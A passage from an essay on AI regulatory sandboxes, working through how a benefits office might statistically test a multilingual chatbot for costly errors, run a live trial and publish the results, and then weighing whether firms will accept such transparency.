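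The office in this example first writes down its question: how often, in each language, does the chatbot give an answer that could cost a claimant money? It lists the errors that count, such as giving a wrong deadline or telling an eligible person not to apply. It then checks its telephone staff's answers and finds that 5% contain such an error. The office sets 5% as the threshold because the chatbot should do no worse than the existing service.

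Next the office decides how many questions to ask. A bad chatbot can get fewer than 5% of answers wrong by luck, so the office sets a stricter limit. Under that limit, a version that errs exactly 5% of the time should have less than a 5% chance of passing. With 400 questions, such a version would make 20 errors on average, and the office can allow no more than 12. With 1,600 questions, the office can allow up to 65. The table shows how better and worse chatbots would fare on each test.

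| | 400 questions, up to 12 errors | 1,600 questions, up to 65 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of passing if it is 3% | 58% | 99% |
| Chance of passing if it is 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Hours of marking for both languages | 133 | 533 |

The marking time assumes that two caseworkers each spend five minutes on every answer. The longer test mainly makes it less likely that a good product fails. With 400 questions, a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, a lower error rate than the telephone staff's, would fail about four times in ten. The office still picks the shorter test because wrongly failing a chatbot only delays it.

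The questions come from anonymised past enquiries, and about one in eight is just a word or two, as in Canada. Native speakers check the translations, and someone other than the supplier runs the test.

Suppose the chatbot makes seven costly errors in English and 27 in the national language. The English version passes, but the other fails and the office doesn't open it to the public. The supplier may fix the fault and try once more, with 400 new questions. The office limits retries because each one gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. A version that erred 5% of the time would have roughly a 30% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

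People who speak the national language keep the telephone line for now. This is unfair, since English speakers get a new service first, and the office might reasonably decide to hold back both versions. It has to decide before it sees the results, because afterwards it will probably give in to pressure to launch.

The English version then goes into a three-month live test, because a correct answer can still mislead someone reading in a hurry. The office offers the chatbot to a random half of English-speaking visitors to its website and compares the share of claims in each half that staff have to send back because of mistakes. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, it needs about 700 claims in each group. Staff also phone some visitors who never filed a claim, because people the chatbot wrongly turned away won't appear in the claims data.

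The chatbot switches off after three months unless the office signs a renewal. The office doesn't sign if significantly more claims come back from the group with the chatbot. If it does sign, the supplier must announce model updates in advance, and the office repeats the 400-question test on each new version before the public can use it.

The office publishes its question and threshold before the test starts. Afterwards it publishes the errors in each language by type, the name and version of the underlying model, the live test results and the decision. If the supplier pulls out halfway, the office still publishes the results so far.

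### Will firms still come?

Firms might refuse these terms. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, spoke to regulators and others who had run or joined sandboxes. Its *Learning from Practice* (2025) reports that organisations hesitate to take part because they fear bad publicity, enforcement, exposure of commercial secrets and losing a head start over competitors. A small state that already gets few applicants could end up with none.

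Norway offers some evidence that openness doesn't keep everyone away. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, gives companies free guidance "in exchange for full openness" about its assessments. It still had projects to choose from in December 2023, when it selected four for its fifth round, according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. CIPL itself recommends that regulators publish exit reports or summaries while protecting confidential material. But Norway's reports are mostly about how the law applies, and a company that accepts that kind of publicity may still refuse to let a regulator publish its error rate.

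Publication could also distort the results. If only companies confident of a good score apply, the published failure rates will be lower than those across the whole market. The regulator can't solve this while the scheme is voluntary, and keeping the results confidential would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The objection is weaker when the state has something the firm wants. A supplier that wants the benefits contract will accept the tests to get it, but a private company with customers elsewhere may not. The state could pay for such a company's test on condition that the company allows publication. Several small states could also publish their results together without naming the companies, which would hide a firm's identity much better than one state with two participants could.

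If strict terms still cut the number of participants from ten to two, the regulator would learn from two sets of results instead of ten, but everybody else would learn more because the confidential scheme would have shown them none. The confidential scheme could be the better choice for a regulator with the staff to use what it learns in private and the power to write rules from it, but few small states have both.

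A sandbox that nobody joins teaches nothing, but it costs little if it has a very small core staff and an end date. One that mainly advertises the country as friendly to innovation teaches little more, and it keeps costing money for as long as the government likes the publicity. Allen expects that publicity to lose value as more countries open sandboxes, because each new one will be a weaker sign of openness to innovation.
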